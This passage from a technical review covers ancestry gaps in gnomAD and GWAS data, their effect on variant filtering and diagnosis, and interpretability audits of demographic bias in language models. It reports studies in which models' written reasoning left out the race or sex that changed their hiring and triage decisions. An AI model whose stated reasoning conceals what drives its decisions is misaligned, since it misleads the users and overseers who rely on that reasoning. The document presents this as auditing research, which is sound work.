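That number is not reliable to two decimal places. The University of Oxford, whose researchers run a public monitor of GWAS participants, gives 89.31% for March 2020 and 95.67% for a later date. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) cites 94.48% from the monitor in September 2024. The share varies because the monitor counts a person again for every study that uses their DNA. In 2021 it showed 3,676 million participants in the United Kingdom, which has 67 million inhabitants.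 Much of this repeat counting comes from researchers who reuse UK Biobank, which holds data on about half a million British volunteers, and usually leave out its roughly 35,000 participants of non-European ancestry. So the 90% describes which data researchers use, and it probably understates the diversity of the genomes that exist.

The imbalance affects diagnosis through polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's risk. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of such scores for heart disease, in which prediction scored 0.77 for White Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some risk variants never enter the scores. Navoly's *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* gives the example of a damaging variant in the heart-muscle gene *TNNT2*, found in a study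 of more than 260,000 Japanese people, that a European-only study could not have detected.

Rare-disease laboratories rely more on gnomAD for allele frequencies. Version 4 includes 807,162 people, of whom about 138,000, or 17%, have non-European ancestry (gnomAD, 2023). More than half came from UK Biobank. The table compares version 4 with the whole genomes in version 3.1, most of which are also in version 4.

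| gnomAD's group | Genomes in v3.1 | Share | People in v4 (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (non-Finnish) | 34,029 | 45% | 590,000 | 73% |
| Finnish | 5,316 | 7% | 32,000 | 4% |
| African/African American | 20,744 | 27% | 37,500 | 5% |
| Admixed American | 7,647 | 10% | 30,000 | 4% |
| South Asian | 2,419 | 3% | 45,500 | 6% |
| East Asian | 2,604 | 3% | 22,400 | 3% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 1,736 | 2% | 14,800 | 2% |
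| Middle Eastern | 158 | 0.2% | 3,000 | 0.4% |
| Amish or unassigned | 1,503 | 2% | 31,700 | 4% |

The African/African American share fell from 27% to 5%, although the number of people in the group almost doubled. Version 4 is therefore better for laboratories that look up frequencies by group, whichever group in the table they use, but worse for laboratories or models that use only the overall frequency, because it is more European overall. The next version should increase both the group's share and its size. gnomAD (2025) planned to release it in 2026 with 414,830 more genomes from All of Us, the US research programme, where almost half of the participants in an earlier release identified with a racial or ethnic minority.

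### How many people a frequency filter needs

If 0.5% of chromosomes in a group carry a harmless variant, a laboratory looking for the cause of a dominant disease should discard it, because such a laboratory discards variants more common than 0.1%. If the reference database includes 200 people from the group, it covers 400 copies of the chromosome, two per person. The probability that none of them carries the variant is 0.995 to the power of 400, or about 13%.

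A single copy isn't enough to discard the variant either, since it could be there by chance. A careful filter removes a variant only if a count that high would be unlikely (say, less than a 5% chance) at a true frequency of 0.1%. In a sample of 400 chromosomes, the filter would need to see at least three copies, and a variant with a true frequency of 0.5% will appear that often only about a third of the time.

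| People sampled from the group | Chance the variant is absent | Chance a careful filter removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 9% |
| 200 | 13% | 32% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 93% |

Even when a group is well sampled, pooling its data with other groups' data can hide how frequent a variant is in that group. If the group makes up 1% of a database and nobody else carries the variant, a frequency of 0.5% within the group becomes 0.5% × 1% = 0.005% overall. The frequency in the patient's own group is five times the 0.1% cut-off, but the overall frequency is one-twentieth of it. A model that receives only the overall figure will treat a harmless variant as extremely rare.

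### One label for several populations

Splitting a database into groups helps only if the groups are narrow enough. gnomAD's *Genetic ancestry* (2023) mentions a disease variant that is 50 times as frequent in Finns as in other Europeans. Finns are about 5% of the Europeans in version 4, so merging the two groups would give a frequency about one-fourteenth of the true figure for Finns. gnomAD keeps Finns separate for this reason, but it puts everyone from Somalis to Nigerians to African Americans in a single group. People who don't match any group closely enough go into a remainder group.

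Many people have ancestors from more than one continent, so a variant's average frequency in a group can combine different frequencies for each ancestry. Local ancestry inference estimates which continent each stretch of a person's DNA came from, which allows frequencies to be calculated separately for each ancestry. *Improved allele frequencies in gnomAD through local ancestry inference* applied the method to 7,612 people in the Admixed American group and 20,250 in the African/African American group. Frequencies differed at least twofold between ancestries for 78.5% of variants in the first group and 85.1% in the second. But the reference panel that gnomAD (2024) describes for the African/African American group has only two categories, African and European, so the method can't distinguish East African DNA from West African DNA.

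African populations are the most genetically diverse in the world, so a single label hides more variation among them than among other populations. Corpas and colleagues looked at *CYP2D6*, a gene for an enzyme that processes up to a quarter of common drugs. For 35% of people in the Sub-Saharan African group, the leading database could not predict how fast the enzyme works, most likely because they carry versions of the gene that nobody has studied. The figure for every other group was 9% or less.

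### Heart-muscle variants misread in Black patients

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. When a laboratory finds the responsible variant in one patient, it can test that patient's relatives, and those without it can usually stop having regular heart checks.

In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (2016), Manrai, Funke and colleagues reviewed a laboratory's records and found that it had told some patients their disease was caused by variants that later evidence showed to be harmless. All of these patients were of African or unspecified ancestry. The variants were much more common in Black Americans than in White Americans, but the studies that first linked them to the disease had compared patients with mostly White healthy people, so the variants looked rare. Simulations suggested that including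 even a small number of Black Americans in the comparison groups would probably have prevented the mistakes. The mistakes could also have harmed patients' relatives, who might have stopped their heart checks because they lacked the harmless variant, even if they carried the real cause.

Larger databases have made this kind of error less likely. The more common problem today is that the laboratory can't tell what a variant does. Pomales-Matos and colleagues report genetic test results for cardiomyopathy in 4,539 White patients and 842 patients from underrepresented groups (African, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander). The test was inconclusive for 24.6% of the White patients and 39.8% of the others. It found a harmful or probably harmful variant in 29.0% of the White patients and 18.4% of the others. Some of the gap in positive results may reflect a real difference in how often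 the disease is genetic, since heart-muscle disease also has causes such as high blood pressure, which are not equally common in every group. The excess of inconclusive results is harder to explain that way, but would be expected if laboratories had seen fewer people of similar ancestry.

### The 100,000 Genomes Project study

The best recent evidence on how these gaps affect patients is Tallman and colleagues' study of the 29,405 patients in the 100,000 Genomes Project. They sorted the patients into eight genetic ancestry groups, plus a category for those who fitted none. The European group had 23,623 patients, the South Asian group 3,030, the West African group 679 and the East African group 159. They compared how many variants the software sent for expert review, how many of those proved to cause disease, and how many patients got a diagnosis. They adjusted for age, sex, type of disease,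 hospital centre, which relatives had been sequenced, and whether the parents were related.

After adjustment, East African patients had 2.77 times as many variants sent for review as European patients (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 3.29). Most other groups had between 1.29 and 1.79 times as many, and the Ashkenazi Jewish group had a quarter fewer. These differences came mainly from variants that change one amino acid in a protein and that the software assessed as possible causes of dominant inherited disease, where the 0.1% cut-off applies. The total number of variants per genome didn't explain them.

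Most of the extra variants were not diagnostic. In the East African group, only 32 of the 955 variants sent for review (3.4%) were diagnostic, compared with 9.3% across all patients. The odds of a variant being diagnostic were about a third of those in the European group (odds ratio 0.32, interval 0.22 to 0.46). The odds ratio was 0.47 for the West African group, 0.65 for the South Asian group and 0.68 for the Middle Eastern group.

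Yet patients in every group were about equally likely to get a diagnosis. The overall rate was 19.3%, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant after adjustment (*p* = 0.165). The software also found a similar share of the known diagnostic variants in each group, about 81% overall. This is probably because the clinical scientists who reviewed the variants by hand rejected the false leads. On this evidence, the database gap made more work for reviewers and left patients with uncertain results, but it did not reduce diagnoses.

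Tallman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the equal rates, because the smaller groups contain few patients with any one disease. A large 2023 UK study of developmental disorders found fewer diagnoses among patients of African ancestry, while a smaller 2024 American study found no difference. The equal rates also depend on experts checking every variant. A laboratory that left the checking to a model using the same faulty frequencies would lose that protection.

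The researchers then tested a remedy. They used data from 33,724 people in a separate British study of COVID-19 to calculate allele frequencies for each of the eight ancestry groups, and added these frequencies to the software's filters. This removed 232 of the 955 East African variants (24.3%), compared with 1.3% of the European ones. All 5,262 diagnostic variants that the software had originally sent for review remained after filtering. The new filters also removed 13 of the 44 variants of uncertain significance that reviewers had recorded in the East African group. Reviewers didn't have to record such variants, so the true number is probably higher.

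Only 114 people in the COVID-19 study belonged to the East African group. When Tallman and colleagues instead used version 4.1 of gnomAD, which has 807,162 people but no East African group, they removed only about 6% of the East African variants. Database size did help where the groups matched. For South Asian patients, using gnomAD removed 12.0% of the variants, compared with 7.9% using the COVID-19 study.

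The filters removed no diagnostic variants, but the East African group, where this matters most, had only 32. The true loss rate there could still be as high as about 9%. The filters also closed only part of the gap. Of the 723 variants left in the East African group, 4.4% were diagnostic, still less than half the overall rate. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that East African patients would still have had about twice as many variants to review as Europeans. A panel of 114 people misses many harmless variants, as the sampling table shows, so a larger panel would probably remove more of them.

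### Variant predictors that rely less on human databases

Laboratories also use software that predicts from a protein's sequence whether a variant will damage it. The same gaps can bias these predictions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaMissense, published in 2023, partly by treating variants that are common in humans or other primates as harmless and variants that nobody has observed as probably harmful. A harmless variant from a poorly sampled population can therefore be labelled harmful in the training data. gnomAD plans to display AlphaMissense scores in its next version, and a laboratory that counted both the score and the variant's rarity as evidence could be partly counting the same sampling gap twice.

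One way around this is to compare proteins across species. A protein position that has stayed the same through hundreds of millions of years of evolution is probably important, and that inference doesn't depend on which humans volunteered for a study. *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) introduced popEVE, a model that takes most of its information from such comparisons. It uses human data mainly to put different proteins on a common scale, and it considers only whether a variant has appeared in people, not how often. The paper reports little sign of ancestry bias in the scores. In a large group of patients with severe developmental disorders, popEVE picked out variants in 442 genes, 123 of them new candidates, and it could often rank the likely cause highly without DNA from the parents. This would help groups whose relatives are less often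 available for testing. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, both parents had been sequenced for 34% of European patients but only 18% of West African patients.

Predictors like this can't replace a well-matched frequency database. The frequency of the *CHAMP1* variant described earlier among East Africans is direct evidence that it doesn't cause a severe childhood disease, while a predictor only estimates damage to the protein. Testing a predictor for ancestry bias is also difficult, because it is usually checked against variants that laboratories have already classified, mostly in patients of European ancestry. Language models that rank genes learn from a published record that is also uneven, with far more on well-studied genes and children than on other genes and adults.

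## Tracing how a language model represents and uses a patient's demographics

An auditor can use gaps in the training data to infer what a model may have learned wrongly, but not whether it applies those errors to a particular patient. To find out, the auditor has to trace how the patient's age, sex or ancestry enters the model and affects its computation. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so researchers can read and alter the numbers inside it while it runs.

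### How demographics reach the model

A patient's demographics reach the model most obviously through explicit wording, such as "42-year-old African-American woman" at the top of a note. Hospital software may also copy the sex, birth date and race fields from the patient's record into the prompt, even if the doctor's note leaves them out.

Names also carry demographic information. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested models that rank emergency patients by urgency. When both the name and the stated gender changed, two models' answers leaned in the same direction. When only the stated gender changed, Gemini 3 Flash showed no lean (a female-to-male ratio of 1.00), but DeepSeek-V3.1 still did (1.57). Hiding patients' names might therefore reduce the lean in Gemini 3 Flash but do little for DeepSeek-V3.1.

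Indirect signs in the notes are the hardest to remove. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted the words that named race from nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. Simple models could still tell the two groups apart, scoring 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 42 doctors each guessed the race of the patients in ten of the Boston notes, they were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses.

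Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. "Russian" and "kosher" pointed to White patients, and so did "pale", "reddened" and "bruising", perhaps because nurses miss these signs more often on dark skin. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73.

A model can use these clues to reproduce unfair treatment. Adam and colleagues simulated a treatment that doctors gave less often to Black patients than to others with the same condition, then trained a model on the redacted notes. A 30-point gap in the training decisions led to a nearly 10-point gap in the model's recommendations. A doctor reviewing those recommendations would probably not notice that race had played a part.

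Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital, where only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. A single internal feature of gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, separated Black from White patients with a score of 0.72, and the score was 0.63 in the 2B version. Even these few explicit mentions could explain much of the result. About a tenth of the hospital's patients are Black, so if the sample had the same mix and clinicians wrote down race only for Black patients, the mentions alone could produce a score of about 0.7. The redacted nursing notes are better evidence that models pick up indirect signs of race.

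### Activation patching

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, that encode information about the token and its context. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used this method on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. When they asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, the patient was a woman 94% of the time, well above the real share. They looked for the source of this as follows:

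1. Give the model the sentence "The patient is Male". At the token "Male", save the output of one layer's MLP, the part of a layer thought to store associations between concepts.
2. Ask the model for a vignette about a patient with multiple sclerosis. At one token of this request, replace the same layer's MLP output with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue, and record the probability that it gives the patient's gender as "Male".
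4. Repeat for every token and every layer.

They measured the effect of each replacement with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of "Male" before the replacement and *p*\* is the probability after it. If the probability rises from 6% to 53%, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5, meaning the replacement closed half the gap between the original probability and 100%. A score of 0 means no change.

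Averaged over six diseases that the model associated with women, the score peaked at layer 18, near the middle of the model, at the last piece of the disease's name. This location is plausible because earlier research found that MLP layers attach known facts to a name once the model has processed all of it. Copying the activations at their normal strength didn't change the patients' sex in the finished vignettes, but doubling them made every patient male and left the quality of the text about the same. Layer 18 can therefore control the patient's sex, but since this took an artificially strong signal, the model may normally use other layers as well.

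Once amplified, activations copied from "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer worked as well as those from text containing the word "male". The "prostate" activations also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, so the model seems to use some of the same mechanisms to process a person's sex inside and outside medicine.

The model made most of its sarcoidosis patients Black and most of its hepatitis B patients Asian. Patching a single layer affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but less than it had affected sex. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers together worked better. The experiment doesn't show why race is more spread out across layers. One possible reason is that English marks sex constantly, with a few words such as "he" and "Ms", while information about race is mixed with countries, languages, surnames and skin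 colour, which the model may handle in different places.

Patching also lets researchers give a patient a sex or race without writing it in the note. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, none of which mentioned depression, and replaced the gendered words with "patient". They then patched in a sex or race and asked whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for "Female" than for "Male", and 8.25 points more often for "Black" than for "White". These are averages over four wordings of the question, with wide spreads of 2.2 and 5.8 points. Stating the demographics in the prompt gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, and the experiment had no record of who later became depressed, so it can't show whether either gap made the answers less accurate.

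### Sparse autoencoders and steering

To use patching, a researcher must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. It is a second network, trained to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of features. In the gemma-2 study it had about 16,000 features, with only a small number active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

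A feature's label depends on the passages used to write it. One gemma-2 feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore relabelled the features using clinical text. The feature that best predicted race responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common in Black patients. It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison.

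Steering means turning a feature up and letting the model continue. If *z* is the list of feature values at a token and *r* is the position of the race feature in that list, then:

*z*′ᵣ = *z*ᵣ + α × *z*ₘₐₓ, with every other feature unchanged

*h*′ = *Wz*′ + *b*

The strength of the push is α, and *z*ₘₐₓ is the largest feature value for that input. The autoencoder uses *W* and *b* to convert the features back into activations, *h*′, which replace the originals.

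Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 hospital summaries and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning up the race feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Turning up a feature for "white" lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 points in the 9B model.

These jumps are probably close to the largest the feature can produce, because Ahsan and Wallace chose α using a score that rewarded "yes" answers and penalised garbled text. The jumps therefore don't measure how much race affects the models' answers on ordinary notes. The feature also responds to prison and gunshot wounds, so turning it up may have suggested violence as well as changing the patient's race. This overlap is still worrying, because a note that activates the feature for either reason could push the model towards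 the same answer.

### Written reasoning that leaves out race

The prompt also asked the models to explain their answers about belligerence, and none of the steered models' explanations contained a word such as "Black" or "racial". For one patient, the 2B model's answer changed from no to yes after steering, and its explanation cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

The models had to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. But larger models that reason before answering can also leave race out of their reasoning. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male candidates with the same CVs. For 63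 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of those cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed biases that their written reasoning never mentioned.

A model's stated reasoning sometimes mentions the demographic facts that influenced its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It counted an influence as unspoken if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that the influence flipped. Several effects of race and sex on hiring met this definition, most of them around 3 to 5 percentage points. In many other combinations of model and factor, the model openly cited the factor. Reading a diagnostic model's reasoning may therefore catch some uses of race, but the absence of any mention is poor evidence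 that race had no effect.

### Switching race features off

If turning a feature up creates a bias, setting it to zero (ablation) might remove one. Ahsan and Wallace first tried ablation on invented patients and compared it with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of vignettes in which the patient was Black.

| Condition in the vignette | Model | Unaltered | With the instruction | Race feature off |
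|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then gave the model real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of each condition. Writing "African-American" in the note instead of "white" multiplied the model's odds of answering yes by about 1.2 for cocaine abuse and for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and by about 1.7 for fibroids. On a set of written cases about pain relief, the 2B model was slightly more likely to recommend treating Black patients, and the 9B model was slightly less likely to.

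Switching off every race-related feature identified (seven in the 2B model, nine in the 9B) made little difference. In three of the five tests, the gap between the Black and White versions didn't change. For fibroids, the odds multiplier fell only from about 1.67 to 1.58. Doing the same in five layers at once was no better. The plain instruction reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

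Ahsan and Wallace suspect that a model's representation of race is more spread out in realistic tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. An invented vignette starts from little more than the name of a condition, so one feature may control most of the association. A real note contains many other clues to race, and removing them all could remove medical information the model needs.

Karvonen and Marks had more success in hiring by editing more of the model. They averaged the activations for prompts about Black and White candidates and took the difference between the averages as a direction, *u*. At every token and layer, they then moved the activations, *v*, to the midpoint between the two groups, *b*, along that direction:

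*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

They did the same for sex. In four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights, this cut gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to less than 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

A direction built from names might reflect some difference between the names other than race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests for this in a model that made approval decisions. Directions built from pairs of names within one racial group were much less effective at turning approvals into denials than directions built from names in different groups.

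The hiring result may not carry over to diagnosis. An employer has no legitimate use for a candidate's race or sex, but a doctor needs to know that lupus is more common in women. Moving the model's representation of every patient to a midpoint between male and female could remove that justified prior too.

### Direct and indirect cues in three open models

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a patient's race in sentences from hospital notes that name it and in sentences that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of birth. For each kind of sentence, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts race from the model's activations, and then looked up which words each probe's directions corresponded to.

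The probes for explicit labels produced words such as "Asian" and "African", while the probes for indirect clues produced places such as Russia, Haiti and Vietnam. The two kinds of probe also led to partly different neurons (the individual units inside an MLP), so deleting race labels from a note would leave some of the model's racial associations untouched. Some neurons linked to Black patients corresponded to "slavery" or "segregation".

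Hu and colleagues next asked the models to guess each patient's race from the indirect clues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. (Russian was the most common language among the White patients in this dataset.) Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral made only 21 errors in total, and in 16 of them it labelled a White patient as Black.

They tried to correct each model's most common error by reversing and amplifying the neurons associated with the wrong answer. Changing the neurons for explicit labels removed the wrong answer in every case, and the new answer was right in 100% of Qwen's cases, 75% of Mistral's and about 80% of Llama's. Changing the neurons for indirect clues worked less well, even in Llama, where the neurons for clues about Asian patients had been consistently active, so a neuron can evidently respond to race without influencing the answer much.

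The success rates are less impressive than they look, because the test included only cases that the models had already got wrong, 16 of them for Mistral. The models also had only three possible answers, so an edit that merely stopped a model from writing "Asian" would often have produced the right label by default. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis.

### The ClinicalBERT audit

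*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* argues that most of the skew in the model's racial associations arises inside the model rather than coming straight from its training notes. If so, correcting the notes may not fix it. Of the 32 significant differences the paper reports in the model's word predictions, 21 (66%) ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, the model was less likely to predict "requested" for a Black man than for a White man in the same sentence, although the word was more common in Black patients' notes.

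The audit calls these reversals "amplification", a word that usually means exaggerating an existing difference. By the audit's definition, a model that made a small difference in the notes ten times larger would count as faithful to them. The total is also hard to check, because the audit lists only 17 significant tests, and its word-by-word comparisons cover 20 pairs, 14 of which are reversals.

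The word counts are a more serious problem. Every rate given for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, or one occurrence in 2,100, which implies that the count covered only about 2,100 words of their notes. "Requested" never appeared in them, but at the rate for White patients it would have appeared only once on average. The audit counts this as a real difference and a reversal. Two more reversals depend on "agreed" appearing 5.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 5.17 times in White patients' notes.

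Even accurate counts wouldn't show where the skew came from. The audit sorted the notes by the race in each patient's admission record, but the model was trained on the text of the notes, which seldom mentions race, so it had few chances to learn which words go with "Black patient" in particular. ClinicalBERT was also built on BERT, a general model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, and could have learned associations from that text. So the audit doesn't show that the model created the skew, or that better training data would fail to reduce it.

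### Evidence from larger models

The patching and steering experiments on patient notes used small open models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Ahsan and Wallace also looked inside gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, and found a feature that responded both to Black identity and to cocaine and prison. They didn't report steering it, so its effect on the model's answers is unknown.

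Outside researchers can't patch or steer closed commercial models, but they can draw some inferences from their answers. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini descriptions of men and women with the same neurological symptoms. The models rated younger women as less urgent because they tended to diagnose them with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects young women. The difference disappeared at age 65, when the disease is rare. A general tendency to take women's symptoms less seriously would probably have persisted at that age, so a learned demographic prior is the more likely explanation. The paper calls this proof, but researchers can't tell from answers alone which internal features produced the difference, or whether editing them would remove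 it.

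## Comparing a model's assumptions with real disease rates

Outside researchers can compare a closed model's answers with real disease rates, even though they can't inspect its internal features for race and sex. An auditor can expose the rates a model assumes in two ways. One is to ask it to invent patients with a disease, then count how many belong to each group. The other is to give it a person's age, sex or race, with no symptoms or test results, and see which disease it names or how likely it rates a disease.

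Asking a model to invent patients with a disease measures *P*(group | disease), the share of patients who belong to a group. Giving it only a person's demographics measures *P*(disease | group), the chance that someone in the group has the disease, which is the demographic prior. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, about 99% of people with breast cancer are women, but only a small minority of women have it.

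### Converting one probability into the other

Bayes' rule connects them:

*P*(disease | group) = *P*(group | disease) × *P*(disease) / *P*(group)

Dividing the equation for women by the equation for men cancels the overall disease rate:

risk ratio = (women's share of patients / men's share of patients) × (men's share of the population / women's share of the population)

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the patients whose sex it gave, 97% were women. The true share is about 66%, a figure that Ahsan and colleagues take from a 1980 study. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a 97% share would make women about 32 times (97/3) as likely as men to have the disease, but they are actually about twice (66/34) as likely.

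The error mostly affects men. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of adults have the disease and a patient's findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 100.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance before the findings | 1.32% | 0.68% |
| Chance implied by GPT-4's patients | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| Real chance after the findings | 57% | 41% |
| Implied chance after the findings | 66% | 6% |

If the model used the same ratio in a diagnosis, it would slightly overestimate a woman's chance of having the disease and almost rule it out in a man with the same joint findings and blood test results. A separate test is needed to check whether it does use that ratio.

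Comparisons by race need the population term because the groups differ in size. Suppose 40% of Americans with HIV are Black, and a model makes 60% of its invented HIV patients Black. Black people are about 12% of the population, so the real risk ratio between Black people and everyone else is (40/60) × (88/12), or about 5. The model's ratio is (60/40) × (88/12), or 11. Without the 88/12 term, the real ratio would be below 1, which would wrongly imply that Black people had the lower risk.

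### The patients that models invent

Zack and colleagues wrote ten prompts asking for a short case description and ran each one 100 times in GPT-4 for each of 18 diseases. They compared the demographics of the generated patients with published US figures. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, but they were overrepresented in tuberculosis and hepatitis B cases. GPT-4 also generated more men than women with COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally.

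*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of them, by 30 percentage points on average. Its successor, GPT-4o, overrepresented men in 11, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four. The table converts some results from both studies into risk ratios, assuming equal numbers of men and women. The real shares in the first three rows are those Ahsan and colleagues cite.

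| Disease and group | Real share of patients | Share of invented patients | Real risk ratio | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, women | 66% | 97% | 1.9 | 32 |
| Multiple sclerosis, women | 76% | 96% | 3.2 | 24 |
| Sarcoidosis, women | 64% | 84% | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Heart attack, men (GPT-4o) | 61% | 93% | 1.6 | 13 |
| Heart failure, men | 50% | 90% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| High blood pressure, men | 49% | 88% | 0.96 | 7.3 |

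In the first four rows, the model outputs exaggerate true differences. The last two rows have almost no true difference to exaggerate. Chinese models show a similar skew. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, men made up 79.2% of the patients with high blood pressure that the model Ernie generated, compared with 42.4% in the national data.

Models newer than GPT-4 can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which might let them correct such errors. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The study used the same 18 conditions, specified a US population, and generated 36,000 vignettes. For each condition, the researchers subtracted each group's published share of patients from its share in the vignettes. The table gives the median error across conditions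 in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

Docking and colleagues counted an error as significant if it exceeded 20 points. o3-mini made significant errors in the racial mix for 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 for 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For sex, o3-mini made significant errors in 10 conditions and the other two models in 12 each. The GPT-4 figures came from the earlier study, where its median error for Black patients was only 15 points. GPT-4 was not rerun with the same prompts, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that reasoning helped, and it may even have made the results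 worse. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to justify its choice of patient and included no numbers.

Both models came out in early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Repeating the test on a current model is fairly easy, because Zack and colleagues published their prevalence figures by race. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) has already reused those figures for ten of the diseases. An auditor who repeats the test should report odds ratios as well as percentage points, because two errors of 20 points can change the odds by very different amounts. Raising a group's share from 40% to 60% multiplies its odds by 2.25, while raising it from 78% to 98% multiplies them by about 14.

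### Typical patients and stated rates

A model may describe nearly every rheumatoid arthritis patient as a woman without assuming that nearly every real patient is one. A rheumatologist asked 100 times to describe a typical patient might reasonably describe a woman every time.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. That would make 60% to 67% of patients female, which doesn't explain why the models in that study assigned these patients female sex almost every time. One possible reason is the way developers tune chatbots. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that tuned models tend to repeat one answer when they should sample at random, although they can describe the right distribution if asked. *Sample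 What You Say* (2026) proposes extra training to close this gap. Raising the randomness setting doesn't close it, which fits Zack and colleagues' finding that the setting made little difference to the patients GPT-4 generated.

The ratio of 32 may therefore overstate what GPT-4 would assume in a diagnosis. It is still the right figure for a medical school that uses the model to write teaching cases, because students would see almost no men with the disease. A tendency to describe typical patients can't explain Ernie's results, since the national data show that the typical Chinese patient with high blood pressure is a woman.

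The obvious remedy is to ask the model for the rate directly. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with large US datasets on health, income, crime and other subjects. They asked each question in two ways. In the first, they asked a plain question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read off the probability the model gave to "yes". In the second, they asked the model to pick the probability from a list of narrow bands. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data.

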